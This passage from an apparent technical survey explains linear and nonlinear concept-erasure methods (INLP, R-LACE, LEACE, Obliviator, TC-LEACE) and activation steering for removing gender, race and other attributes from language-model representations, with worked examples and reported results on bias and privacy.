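BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so 300 rounds remove a large part of the space, including information unrelated to gender. An example shows how INLP can remove more than necessary. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Two groups of equal size have mean representations $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Across both groups together, $x_1$ has a variance of 4, $x_2$ has a variance of 2, and the two are uncorrelated.

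The best least-squares predictor of a person's group is proportional to $x_1 + 2x_2$. The groups differ equally on both numbers, but $x_2$ varies less overall, so the predictor gives it more weight. If INLP used this predictor, it would remove the direction $(1,2)$ and move the group means to $(0.4,-0.2)$ and $(-0.4,0.2)$. The means would still differ, so INLP would need a second round, which would remove the only direction left and put everyone at $(0,0)$. Removing the direction $(1,1)$ instead would bring both means to $(0,0)$ in one step and keep the other dimension.

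Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that for least-squares regression the best direction to remove is the covariance between the representation and the attribute, which is $(1,1)$ here. They had no such formula for classifiers, so they treated the problem as a game between a predictor and a projection:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n}\ell\big(a_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

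Here $x_n$ is the representation of person $n$, $a_n$ is the person's attribute, and $\ell$ measures the prediction error. The weights $\theta$ minimise the error, while the projection $P$, which can remove at most $k$ directions, maximises it. The projection has to work against every linear predictor, whereas each round of INLP targets only the most recently trained one.

This game is hard to solve directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The researchers therefore also allowed matrices that remove a direction partially, which makes the set of options convex and easier to search. They then alternated between improving $\theta$ and $P$. They called this method relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE).

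A linear classifier identified gender from BERT's representations of biographies with 99.3% accuracy. After R-LACE removed one direction, accuracy fell to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the larger group. After one round of INLP, accuracy was still 99.0%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions to match R-LACE's result, and it reduced accuracy on professions far more. But R-LACE lowered the true-positive-rate gap only from 0.145 to 0.109, so three-quarters of the gap remained even though no linear classifier could find gender in the data as a whole.

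An even simpler direction to remove is the difference between the two groups' means, which Karvonen and Marks also used. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared removing this direction with 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors. The single projection removed gender information about as well as INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. But INLP scored better on a test of how strongly male and female names are associated with other words, such as words about careers and family.

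### The smallest edit that equalises the groups

Representations are linearly guarded when no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this is true exactly when every group has the same mean representation, which explains why the difference between means is so important.

Equal means are sufficient for any linear predictor and any convex measure of error, such as squared error. By convexity, the average error within a group is at least the error from giving everyone in the group the group's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, this average prediction is also the prediction for the group's mean representation. If all groups have the same mean, the average prediction is the same for every group, so the predictor cannot beat the best constant guess.

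Equal means are also necessary. If the means differ, a classifier can improve on the best constant guess by adding a small weight along the difference between them. This changes one group's average score relative to the other's, and if the weight has the right sign, it lowers cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers.

The theorem guarantees equal average scores, but decisions can still be unequal. Suppose a linear model gives three men scores of 60, 60 and 90, and three women 50, 80 and 80. Both groups average 70, but an employer who interviews everyone who scores above 70 would interview one man and two women.

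Many transformations equalise the means. Replacing every vector with zeros would do it, but would also erase everything else. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear transformation, plus a constant shift, that equalises them with the smallest average squared change:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}\,(x-\mu)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the original representation, and $r(x)$ is the edited one.
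- $\mu$ is the mean of all the representations, across groups.
- $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. $\Sigma^{1/2}$ is its square root, the matrix that gives $\Sigma$ when multiplied by itself.
- $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. It reverses the effect of $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and ignores directions in which the data do not vary.
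- $P$ is a projection onto the attribute's direction in the rescaled space. With two groups whose means differ by $d$, it is $uu^\top/(u^\top u)$, where $u = \Sigma^{+1/2}d$.

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the overall mean, rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, and keeps only the part along the attribute's direction. It then reverses the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original vector. With more than two groups, the projection covers several directions, but fewer than the number of groups, so six racial groups require at most five.

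In the two-number example, $\mu$ is $(0,0)$, $\Sigma$ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, and $d$ points along $(1,1)$. This gives $u \propto (1/2,\ 1/\sqrt{2})$. The formula then simplifies to the first line below, and the second is the plain projection that removes $(1,1)$:

$$\text{LEACE:}\quad x \mapsto x - (1,1)\,\frac{x_1+2x_2}{3}$$

$$\text{Plain projection:}\quad x \mapsto x - (1,1)\,\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

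| | LEACE | Plain projection |
|---|---|---|
| Group means after the edit | both (0, 0) | both (0, 0) |
| The point (3, 0) moves to | (2, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Squared change for (3, 0) | 2 | 4.5 |
| The point (0, 3) moves to | (−2, 1) | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Squared change for (0, 3) | 8 | 4.5 |
| Average squared change over everyone | 2.67 | 3 |

The variances give averages of $2(4 + 4\times 2)/9 = 2.67$ for LEACE and $2(4+2)/4 = 3$ for projection. Both methods move each point along $(1,1)$, but LEACE moves it in proportion to $x_1 + 2x_2$, the best linear predictor of the person's group. It therefore moves $(3,0)$ less than projection does, and $(0,3)$ more. LEACE has the lower average because $x_1$ varies more than $x_2$.

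If the two numbers had equal variances, LEACE and plain projection would be identical. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved this in *MidSteer* for any number of dimensions, provided the dimensions are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance. This links LEACE to activation steering, which often uses plain projection to suppress a concept while a model runs.

Whether the smaller change is useful depends on how the edited vector is used. In the example, LEACE always returns a multiple of $(2,-1)$ and projection a multiple of $(1,-1)$, and both multiples depend only on $x_1 - x_2$. A new linear classifier could therefore do equally well with either. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege et al., 2025) proved that this holds for any two projections that remove the same directions, as long as the new classifier's training does not penalise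 large weights. But the layers of a pretrained language model are normally left unchanged, and they were trained on unedited vectors, so smaller edits should disrupt them less.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for the same kind of biographies. Linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, and fitting LEACE took about a hundredth as long as fitting R-LACE. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors. A likely reason is that LEACE had equalised the means over the whole dataset but not within each profession, so the new classifier could still use gender differences among nurses, for example.

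LEACE needs attribute labels for fitting but not afterwards, so an employer could use it without asking applicants their gender. If the labels are also available afterwards, a variant called Oracle LEACE makes a smaller edit by shifting each group's mean directly to the overall mean. In the two-number example, this lowers the average squared change from 2.67 to 2.

### From one vector to thousands

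Linear guardedness fits the biography experiments well because each text became one vector, which only a linear classifier used. A generative model computes a separate vector for every token at every layer, and its attention steps and MLPs process these vectors nonlinearly. A 32-layer model reading a 500-token résumé computes 16,000 of them. Erasing gender only at the name would achieve little, because earlier attention steps may already have copied the information to other positions.

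Erasure also requires labels, and most tokens don't have an obvious one. Laura is a woman, but the word "managed" in her résumé has no gender. A researcher could label every token with the applicant's gender. But LEACE would then equalise only the means over all tokens together, so the means at particular positions, such as names and pronouns, could still differ.

Some researchers avoid this problem by averaging the vectors of all tokens and using one label for the whole text. The guarantee then applies only to the average. For example, if men's vectors are higher than women's at one token and lower by the same amount at another, the averages match but both tokens still reveal gender. Gaintseva and colleagues instead used activations at the last token of the prompt, which can contain information from everything before it. This gives each prompt one vector per layer, but the guarantee again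 doesn't cover the earlier tokens.

It is also unclear what a representation without gender should mean. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, used LEACE only on medical texts, where a symptom can be absent. It considered erasure ill-defined for gender, because changing a person's gender replaces one value with another and there is no natural zero. LEACE does not need a zero, since it only moves the groups to a shared mean, but the objection still matters because the position of that mean can affect how later layers respond. If 80% of the texts used for fitting are about men, the shared mean is four times as close to the men's original mean as to the women's, and the model might then treat everyone more like a man. Fitting on equal numbers of texts about men and women would put the shared mean halfway between the groups, but a nonlinear layer might still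 not treat that point as neutral.

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. Suppose that after the edit, men's values along some direction are −2 or 2 equally often, while women's are always 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. But if the next layer computes the absolute value, it produces 2 for every man and 0 for every woman, and a linear probe can separate the two groups perfectly.

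*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a similar result. The study applied LEACE to every token after one block of the model to erase a measure of how spread out an object appears. After one more attention step, linear probes could read this measure nearly as well as without the edit. The experiment did not establish whether the model had recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. LEACE's guarantee of erasure also covered only the average over tokens, so some linear information may have survived at individual positions. The model processes astronomical data, but language models use the same kind of attention.

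### Erasing at every layer

An obvious response is to repeat the erasure at every layer. INLP is poorly suited to this. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a single layer of BERT, 20 rounds took away 360 dimensions without fully removing the information. LEACE removed it with 17, one fewer than the number of categories. They therefore built a procedure called concept scrubbing on LEACE:

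1. Collect the vectors that enter the first layer, fit LEACE to them and apply it.
2. Run the edited vectors through that layer to get the inputs to the next one, then fit and apply a new LEACE transformation.
3. Continue until the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers. If researchers fitted every transformation on the unedited model and then applied them all at once, the later ones would no longer match their inputs and might leave part of the concept in place.

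Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. A standard program can tag every token automatically, which solved the labelling problem. They used about 4.2 million tokens for fitting and the same number for testing. For comparison, they also removed random directions and ran the procedure with SAL, an older method that uses a plain projection. The table shows each model's bits per byte of text, which are higher when the model predicts the text worse. The last column is for a baseline that uses only each token's frequency, not its context.

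| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the damage from LEACE did not come simply from removing dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. They attribute the larger losses with SAL to unnecessary damage to other features. Some of the loss with LEACE could have the same cause. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than the baseline that ignores context, which suggests that the edits disrupted more than grammar.

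LEACE also caused a numerical problem because, unlike plain projection, it can make a vector longer. In the two-number example, it moves $(1,-1)$ to $(1.33,-0.67)$, raising the squared length from 2 to 2.22. In some models, the vectors at certain layers grew until the calculation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with a plain projection just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The mixture still guards the attribute because both methods equalise the group means.

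Scrubbing seems to prevent later layers from rebuilding a concept in linear form. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used it to remove grammatical relations from models that translate sentences or convert them into formal representations of their meaning, then trained linear probes on the encoder's final layer. The highest probe accuracy was 9.7%, when all the grammatical relations were removed together. Low accuracy is partly expected, because scrubbing equalises the means at the final layer too.

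These experiments removed grammatical information rather than a protected attribute, so they do not show that scrubbing would make a large language model fairer. Gender might be easier to remove with less harm to prediction, because many sentences can continue in the same way whether they are about a man or a woman, whereas every word has a part of speech that helps to predict the next word. But a program cannot tag each token with a gender as it can with a part of speech. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on much narrower concepts, with tests of whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.

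## What information survives removal, and what does removal cost?

Linear erasure can leave much of the targeted information in place, and the early methods left more than necessary. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender information remained in word vectors after debiasing. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors into two groups without any gender labels. After the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, the groups matched the words' original leanings in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. After another method, which tries to confine gender to a single coordinate, they matched in 85.6% of cases. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the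 leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy after the first method and 96.5% after the second.

The words stayed close together because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between them. "Nurse", for example, was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé classifier that learned to mark down one of these words would probably mark down the others too.

These results alone do not show that the remaining information was nonlinear. The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have done about as well. Both debiasing methods targeted a single gender direction, and LEACE would have removed the linear information they missed. But there is some information that no linear method can remove.

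### Equal averages can hide a difference

Two groups with equal means can still be easy to tell apart, as in the earlier example of a layer that computes absolute values. Suppose one number in a representation is 0 for every woman, −1 for half of the men and +1 for the other half. LEACE does not change this number, but a small neural network can identify everyone's gender from its absolute value.

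Even a simple cut-off at 0.5 would classify 75% of people correctly if there were as many women as men. This doesn't contradict the theorem about equal means, because it covers convex measures of error, such as the one logistic regression minimises, and not accuracy.

To remove such information, a method needs a measure of dependence that can detect it. Akbari and colleagues use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares pairs of people. If two people of the same gender tend to have more similar representations than two people of different genders, the representations contain information about gender. For $n$ people, the estimate is

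$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

- $K$ is a table of similarities between representations, with one entry for each pair of people.
- $L$ is a table of similarities between attributes, for example 1 if two people have the same gender and 0 if not.
- $H$ is a matrix that subtracts the averages from a table's rows or columns.
- $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of the result. This is the same as multiplying each entry of $K$ by the matching entry of the centred $L$ and adding up the products.

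With equal numbers of men and women, the formula reduces to a quarter of the difference between the average similarity within genders and the average similarity between them. Which differences it detects depends on the definition of similarity. Suppose two women are at 0, two men are at −1 and +1, and the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is $e^{-(x-x')^2}$. This gives 1 for identical numbers, 0.37 for numbers 1 apart and 0.02 for numbers 2 apart. The average is 0.755 within genders (counting each person's similarity to themselves) and 0.368 between them, so HSIC is 0.097. If similarity is instead the product $xx'$, both averages are 0 and so is HSIC, because that version detects only differences in means, and both genders have a mean of 0.

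With a similarity function like the first one, HSIC over the whole population is zero only if the representation and the attribute are statistically independent. If it is zero, no classifier of any kind can predict the attribute from the representation better than a constant guess.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues built an erasure method called Obliviator on this measure. It leaves the language model unchanged and transforms the vectors that the model produces, repeating two steps:

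1. Train a small neural network that turns the current vectors $x_i$ into new vectors $z$. Training lowers the HSIC between $z$ and the attribute $a$, and rewards a high HSIC between $z$ and whatever is worth keeping. That includes the original vectors $x$, the current vectors and, if labels are available, the outcome $y$ that someone wants to predict. The network minimises

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(z,a) - \tau_x\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x) - \tau_i\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,x_i) - \tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,y)$$

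where the weights $\tau$ set the importance of each term.

2. Search for smooth functions of $z$ that vary as closely as possible with the information worth keeping, allowing only functions whose covariance with the attribute is zero. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

The second step makes it easier for the next network to preserve the useful information. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the repeated steps, erasure levelled off before it was complete, even with four hidden layers.

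They tested Obliviator on the web biographies from the earlier erasure experiments, a dataset that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019). Always guessing "male" is right for about 54% of these people. Nonlinear classifiers could identify gender from BERT's vectors with 99.4% accuracy, and Obliviator reduced this to about the 54% baseline. With the best earlier method, accuracy stayed 8 percentage points above the baseline, or 14 points when the researchers had first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions. Without profession labels, erasure took about eight minutes on one graphics processor, and two-thirds of that time was spent reducing accuracy from 60% to the baseline.

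Evidence that an attribute has been completely erased depends on the classifiers used to test for it. In one trial, neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, predicted it from the same vectors with about 80% accuracy. Akbari and colleagues therefore ran ten probes of the two types each time and reported the highest accuracy, though an untested kind of classifier could still do better.

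Erasure also made profession predictions more equal between men and women. The gap in true-positive rate, again taken as a root mean square over professions, fell from 0.157 to 0.046 for BERT and from 0.152 to 0.066 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Neither gap reached zero, because representations can still reveal gender within a profession.

Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure reduced accuracy less on representations from more capable models. The trade-off was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, but better for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With profession labels, DeepSeek's model lost little accuracy even when erasure was complete. They attribute this to better models keeping gender and profession more separate.

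That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The models differed in more than capability. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions and DeepSeek's have 4,096. BERT's vectors also came from one special token, while the other models' vectors were averages over all tokens. In a later comparison, Obliviator's profession accuracy near full erasure was 56% to 61% for BERT and roughly 50% to 70% for DeepSeek, depending on the version of the method. All of these models are far smaller than current ones.

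### Matching distributions and rebuilding the input

Obliviator's networks can distort the vectors in complicated ways. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) instead restricts the edit to a projection. Its method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that makes the whole distribution of men's vectors match that of women's.

It measures the mismatch with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity among women plus the average among men, minus twice the average similarity between a woman and a man. In the example above, this is 1 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77. For two groups of equal size, the squared MMD is exactly eight times the HSIC, so LEOPARD and Obliviator minimise essentially the same quantity, but over different sets of edits.

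The user of LEOPARD chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of both the attribute and everything else. Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by running a version of LEACE first, because the search for a projection had trouble removing strong linear signals. A projection can also remove more than necessary when the information is nonlinear. If a number is −1 or +1 for men and 0 for women, the only projection that hides gender deletes that number. On a set of tweets, the researchers kept only 15 dimensions and could still predict the writer's dialect, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race, with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

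Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published a different approach in October. They train two networks together. An encoder turns the original vector $x$ into an erased vector $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the person's attribute $a$. The training objective is

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,a)$$

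The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the encoder doesn't need to store it in $z$, but it must store everything else for the decoder to rebuild the original.

Suppose a representation is a single number, 1 or 2 for women and 11 or 12 for men, with all four values equally common. The last digit stands for something useful, such as level of experience. An ideal encoder keeps only that digit. The decoder takes the digit and a gender and returns a full number, so 2 and "man" give 12. If a woman's number is 2, replacing "woman" with "man" in the decoder's input also gives 12, which is her counterfactual representation.

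The last digit is also the most that anyone could keep in this example. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound for perfect erasure:

$$I(z;x) \le H(x \mid a)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the erased vector retains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the attribute is known. For example, an original with four equally common values carries 2 bits. If knowing the gender leaves two possible values, perfect erasure can keep at most 1 bit. The proof assumes a finite number of possible representations, each occurring in only one group. The bound does not determine whether a particular task needs the lost information.

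The table shows results for BERT on the biographies. The first three rows are from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the rest are from Simai and colleagues. The two groups used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9 | 65.5 |
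| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Reconstruction plus independence | about 56 | about 74 |

The method of Simai and colleagues kept the most accuracy, although it used no profession labels. It also did better than Obliviator on vectors from GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek. Its accuracy on DeepSeek, 76%, was only slightly higher than on BERT, so a more capable model made little difference here. Its advantage over Obliviator probably comes from how it preserves information. HSIC is a good measure of what to remove because it is zero exactly when two things are independent, but a higher HSIC does not always mean more information. For example, multiplying every vector by a constant changes HSIC but not the information.

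None of these methods guarantees that a trained eraser hides the attribute from every classifier. LEOPARD and Obliviator would erase it perfectly if the measured dependence were exactly zero in the whole population, but training only makes it small on a sample. Running LEACE first guarantees only equal means on the data used for fitting. Simai and colleagues proved that if $z$ is independent of the attribute and the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly, then $z$ keeps as much information as the upper bound allows. This preservation guarantee also applies only to an ideal solution, which training may not reach.

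Their analysis also assumes that a representation consists of the attribute and other content that is independent of it. In real biographies, however, gender is correlated with work history, interests and profession. Simai and colleagues therefore simulated data in which one of three hidden numbers depended on the attribute to a varying degree. The attribute remained undetectable at every level of dependence, and the two independent numbers survived almost intact, but the third became harder to recover as the dependence grew. Erasing an attribute therefore also erases information correlated with it, which in a hiring system may include part of the outcome the employer wants to predict.

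### When the attribute predicts the outcome

Akbari and colleagues measured how much erasing dialect reduces accuracy in classifying tweets as happy or sad. They varied how strongly sentiment was associated with dialect, then erased dialect until probes could identify it only 55% of the time. When each sentiment had an even mix of dialects, accuracy on sentiment fell only slightly, from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

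They attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of how dialect and sentiment are related. Based on the DeepSeek results, they also suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and may not be inherent in the data. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved in November that part of the loss is unavoidable when the attribute and the outcome are associated.

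Their proof is short. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, let $Y$ be 1 for people whose records say they are qualified, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be the shares of men and women with $Y=1$. The association between the two is $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$. Take any linear score $s$ computed from the representations, and suppose that it reveals nothing about gender among people with the same record. Qualified men and qualified women then have the same average score, $m_1$, and unqualified men and women also share an average, $m_0$. The average for everyone in group $a$ is

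$$E[s \mid A=a] = \pi_a m_1 + (1-\pi_a)m_0 = m_0 + \pi_a(m_1-m_0)$$

Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives

$$E[s \mid A=1] - E[s \mid A=0] = \beta\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Linear guardedness requires the two overall averages to be equal, so $\beta(m_1-m_0)=0$. If $\beta$ is not zero, then $m_1=m_0$, and the score no longer distinguishes qualified from unqualified people on average. An eraser can therefore equalise the groups overall or within each label, but doing both removes the linear signal about the outcome.

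Suppose the records list 80% of men and 20% of women as qualified, so $\beta = 0.6$. Before erasure, qualified people average 80 points and unqualified people 40, whatever their gender. Men then average 72 and women 48, and the difference of 24 is $0.6 \times 40$. One way to equalise the overall averages is to take 12 points from every man and give 12 to every woman:

| Average score | Before | After |
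|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 80 | 68 |
| Unqualified men | 40 | 28 |
| Qualified women | 80 | 92 |
| Unqualified women | 40 | 52 |
| All men | 72 | 60 |
| All women | 48 | 60 |

Among people with the same record, women now score 24 points higher than men, so the score reveals gender. It also ranks people less well. The lead of qualified men over unqualified women has shrunk from 40 points to 16, while the lead of qualified women over unqualified men has grown to 64. With equal numbers of men and women, 64% of all pairs of a qualified and an unqualified person consist of a qualified man and an unqualified woman, and only 4% consist of a qualified woman and an unqualified man.

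Nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the problem. He and colleagues proved that if a representation is fully independent of the attribute but still useful for predicting an outcome associated with it, the representation must reveal the attribute among people with the same outcome. Independence also limits accuracy. If interview decisions are independent of gender, the employer must interview the same share of men and women. If it interviews half of each, it rejects at least 30% of the men despite their good records and interviews at least 30% of the women despite their poor ones, so at most 70% of its decisions agree with the records. Interviewing a different share doesn't raise this limit.

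### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues propose equalising the groups within each label and accepting the overall difference that follows. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses the same least-squares approach as LEACE. With two groups and two labels, it removes at most two directions, one for each label, whereas LEACE removes one. In the invented example, it would leave the scores unchanged because men and women with the same record already have equal averages. Fitting it requires each person's attribute and outcome, but applying it requires neither.

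The study is about privacy. Hospitals increasingly share the vectors that a model computes from medical images instead of the images themselves. A recipient who is allowed to use them to predict a diagnosis should not be able to learn anything about the patient beyond what the diagnosis implies.

The test used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The authorised task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so $\beta$ is 0.77.

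The table gives results for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. Each number is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the chest tube, both cases come from patients with the same diagnosis.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
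| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, linear attack | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube, linear or nonlinear attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy that the linear classifier lost with LEACE. The best attack for detecting the chest tube succeeded about equally often with both methods, and neither came close to hiding the tube from it. The neural network lost little accuracy with either method, so linear erasure mainly reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers, which are also the only kind it protects against.

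A standard audit would have missed the leak. After LEACE, an attacker who did not know the diagnosis scored 0.804 across all patients. Using the diagnosis alone would score 0.886, so the vectors seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. The leak appeared only when the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis. However, each test set had only 34 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, so the results for that group are uncertain.

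He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using vectors from four image models. In one pair, the task is to predict smiling and the sensitive attribute is high cheekbones. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage within labels in place. On the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of LEACE's loss of accuracy on comparisons between the two groups. On the third with the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the task and the sensitive attribute are strongly associated.

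### From privacy to fairness

The incompatibility proof applies unchanged to fairness because it does not depend on the reason for removing the attribute. Equal group means overall are the linear counterpart of demographic parity. Equal group means within each label are the linear counterpart of equalised odds, which adds equal false-positive rates to the equal true-positive rates that equal opportunity requires.

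The measurements apply less well to fairness. A chest tube is not a protected attribute, and the CelebA attributes only stand in for sensitive ones. Detecting an attribute in a vector also doesn't show that a model treats people unfairly because of it, since a hiring model can encode gender without using it. By contrast, a hospital has failed to protect a patient's privacy if someone can work out that the patient had a chest tube, even if nobody acts on it.

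Fairness also depends on whether the labels are right. In the privacy study this could be assumed, because experts had marked the images. An employer with reason to distrust its managers' ratings might prefer to equalise the groups overall, since equalising them within each rating would preserve the managers' bias. Its model would then agree with the ratings less often, but some of the disagreements would correct biased ratings. In medicine, equalising overall can be the worse choice, because some diseases really are more common in one sex, and He and colleagues warn that erasing sex from medical vectors across all patients would also suppress that difference, making some sick patients harder to identify.

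## Can editing activations make a running language model fairer?

Most of the erasure experiments so far edited a finished vector and passed it to a separate classifier. Activation steering edits activations while the model is still computing its answer, so the change affects the later layers and the generated text. The method requires a direction that represents the attribute and a rule for moving activations along it.

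### Finding the direction

Counterfactual pairs are a good source of directions. Take $n$ résumés, write each once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and record the activations $h$ of both versions at some layer. The direction is the average difference:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h(x_i^{\text{man}}) - h(x_i^{\text{woman}})\right]$$

The direction is again the difference between the two groups' averages, but because every résumé appears in both groups, differences in experience or occupation cancel out. With ordinary, unpaired résumés, more of the women might be nurses. The direction would then partly encode nursing, and an edit along it would affect nurses of either gender.

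Dividing $d$ by its length gives a vector $u$ of length 1, and the dot product $\langle v,u\rangle$ gives the position of an activation $v$ along the direction. A direction can also be extracted without labelled data, as Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) do for gender in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, using probabilities as weights.

### Adding, zeroing and affine editing

Suppose the men's versions average 4 along the direction and the women's average 2. There are three common ways to edit an activation $v$:

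- Adding a vector: $v' = v + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign.
- Zeroing the component: $v' = v - \langle v,u\rangle\,u$.
- Affine editing: $v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$, where $b$ is a target value. Here $b$ is the midpoint between the groups, $(4+2)/2 = 3$.

| | Before | Adding, with α = −1 | Zeroing | Affine editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One activation | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3 |
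| Men's average | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Women's average | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Adding the same vector to everyone's activations moves both groups equally, so the difference of 2 between them remains. This can still change the model's decisions, which makes addition useful for testing whether a direction affects those decisions. For example, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a test that adds demographic difference vectors to prompts about credit decisions. The test applies them at every second layer, in both directions and at strengths up to 40, and counts how many decisions flip.

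Zeroing and affine editing both remove the difference along the direction, but in this example zero is outside the range that the later layers usually receive, 2 units below the women's average and 4 below the men's. If the averages were 402 and 400, the affine edit would move a typical activation by 1 and zeroing would move it by about 400. Repeating such a large change at every token and layer could easily break a model. In preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, zeroing race and gender directions worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest Gemma-3's unusually large activations as a possible reason.

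### Editing a model that screens résumés

Their main experiments used 111 real résumés of people in information technology, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. The model decided whether to interview the candidate, answering either with a bare yes or no or after a sentence or two of reasoning. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
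- a warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, because of the legal consequences
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements
- a long statement of principles about equal opportunity

In the simple setting, these instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Realistic context raised the gap to as much as 12 points on average over the four instructions, and up to 15 points for some individual instructions. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The context came from the careers pages of Meta and General Motors, and some prompts also included the detail that the company had more than 200 applicants and could interview only 10.

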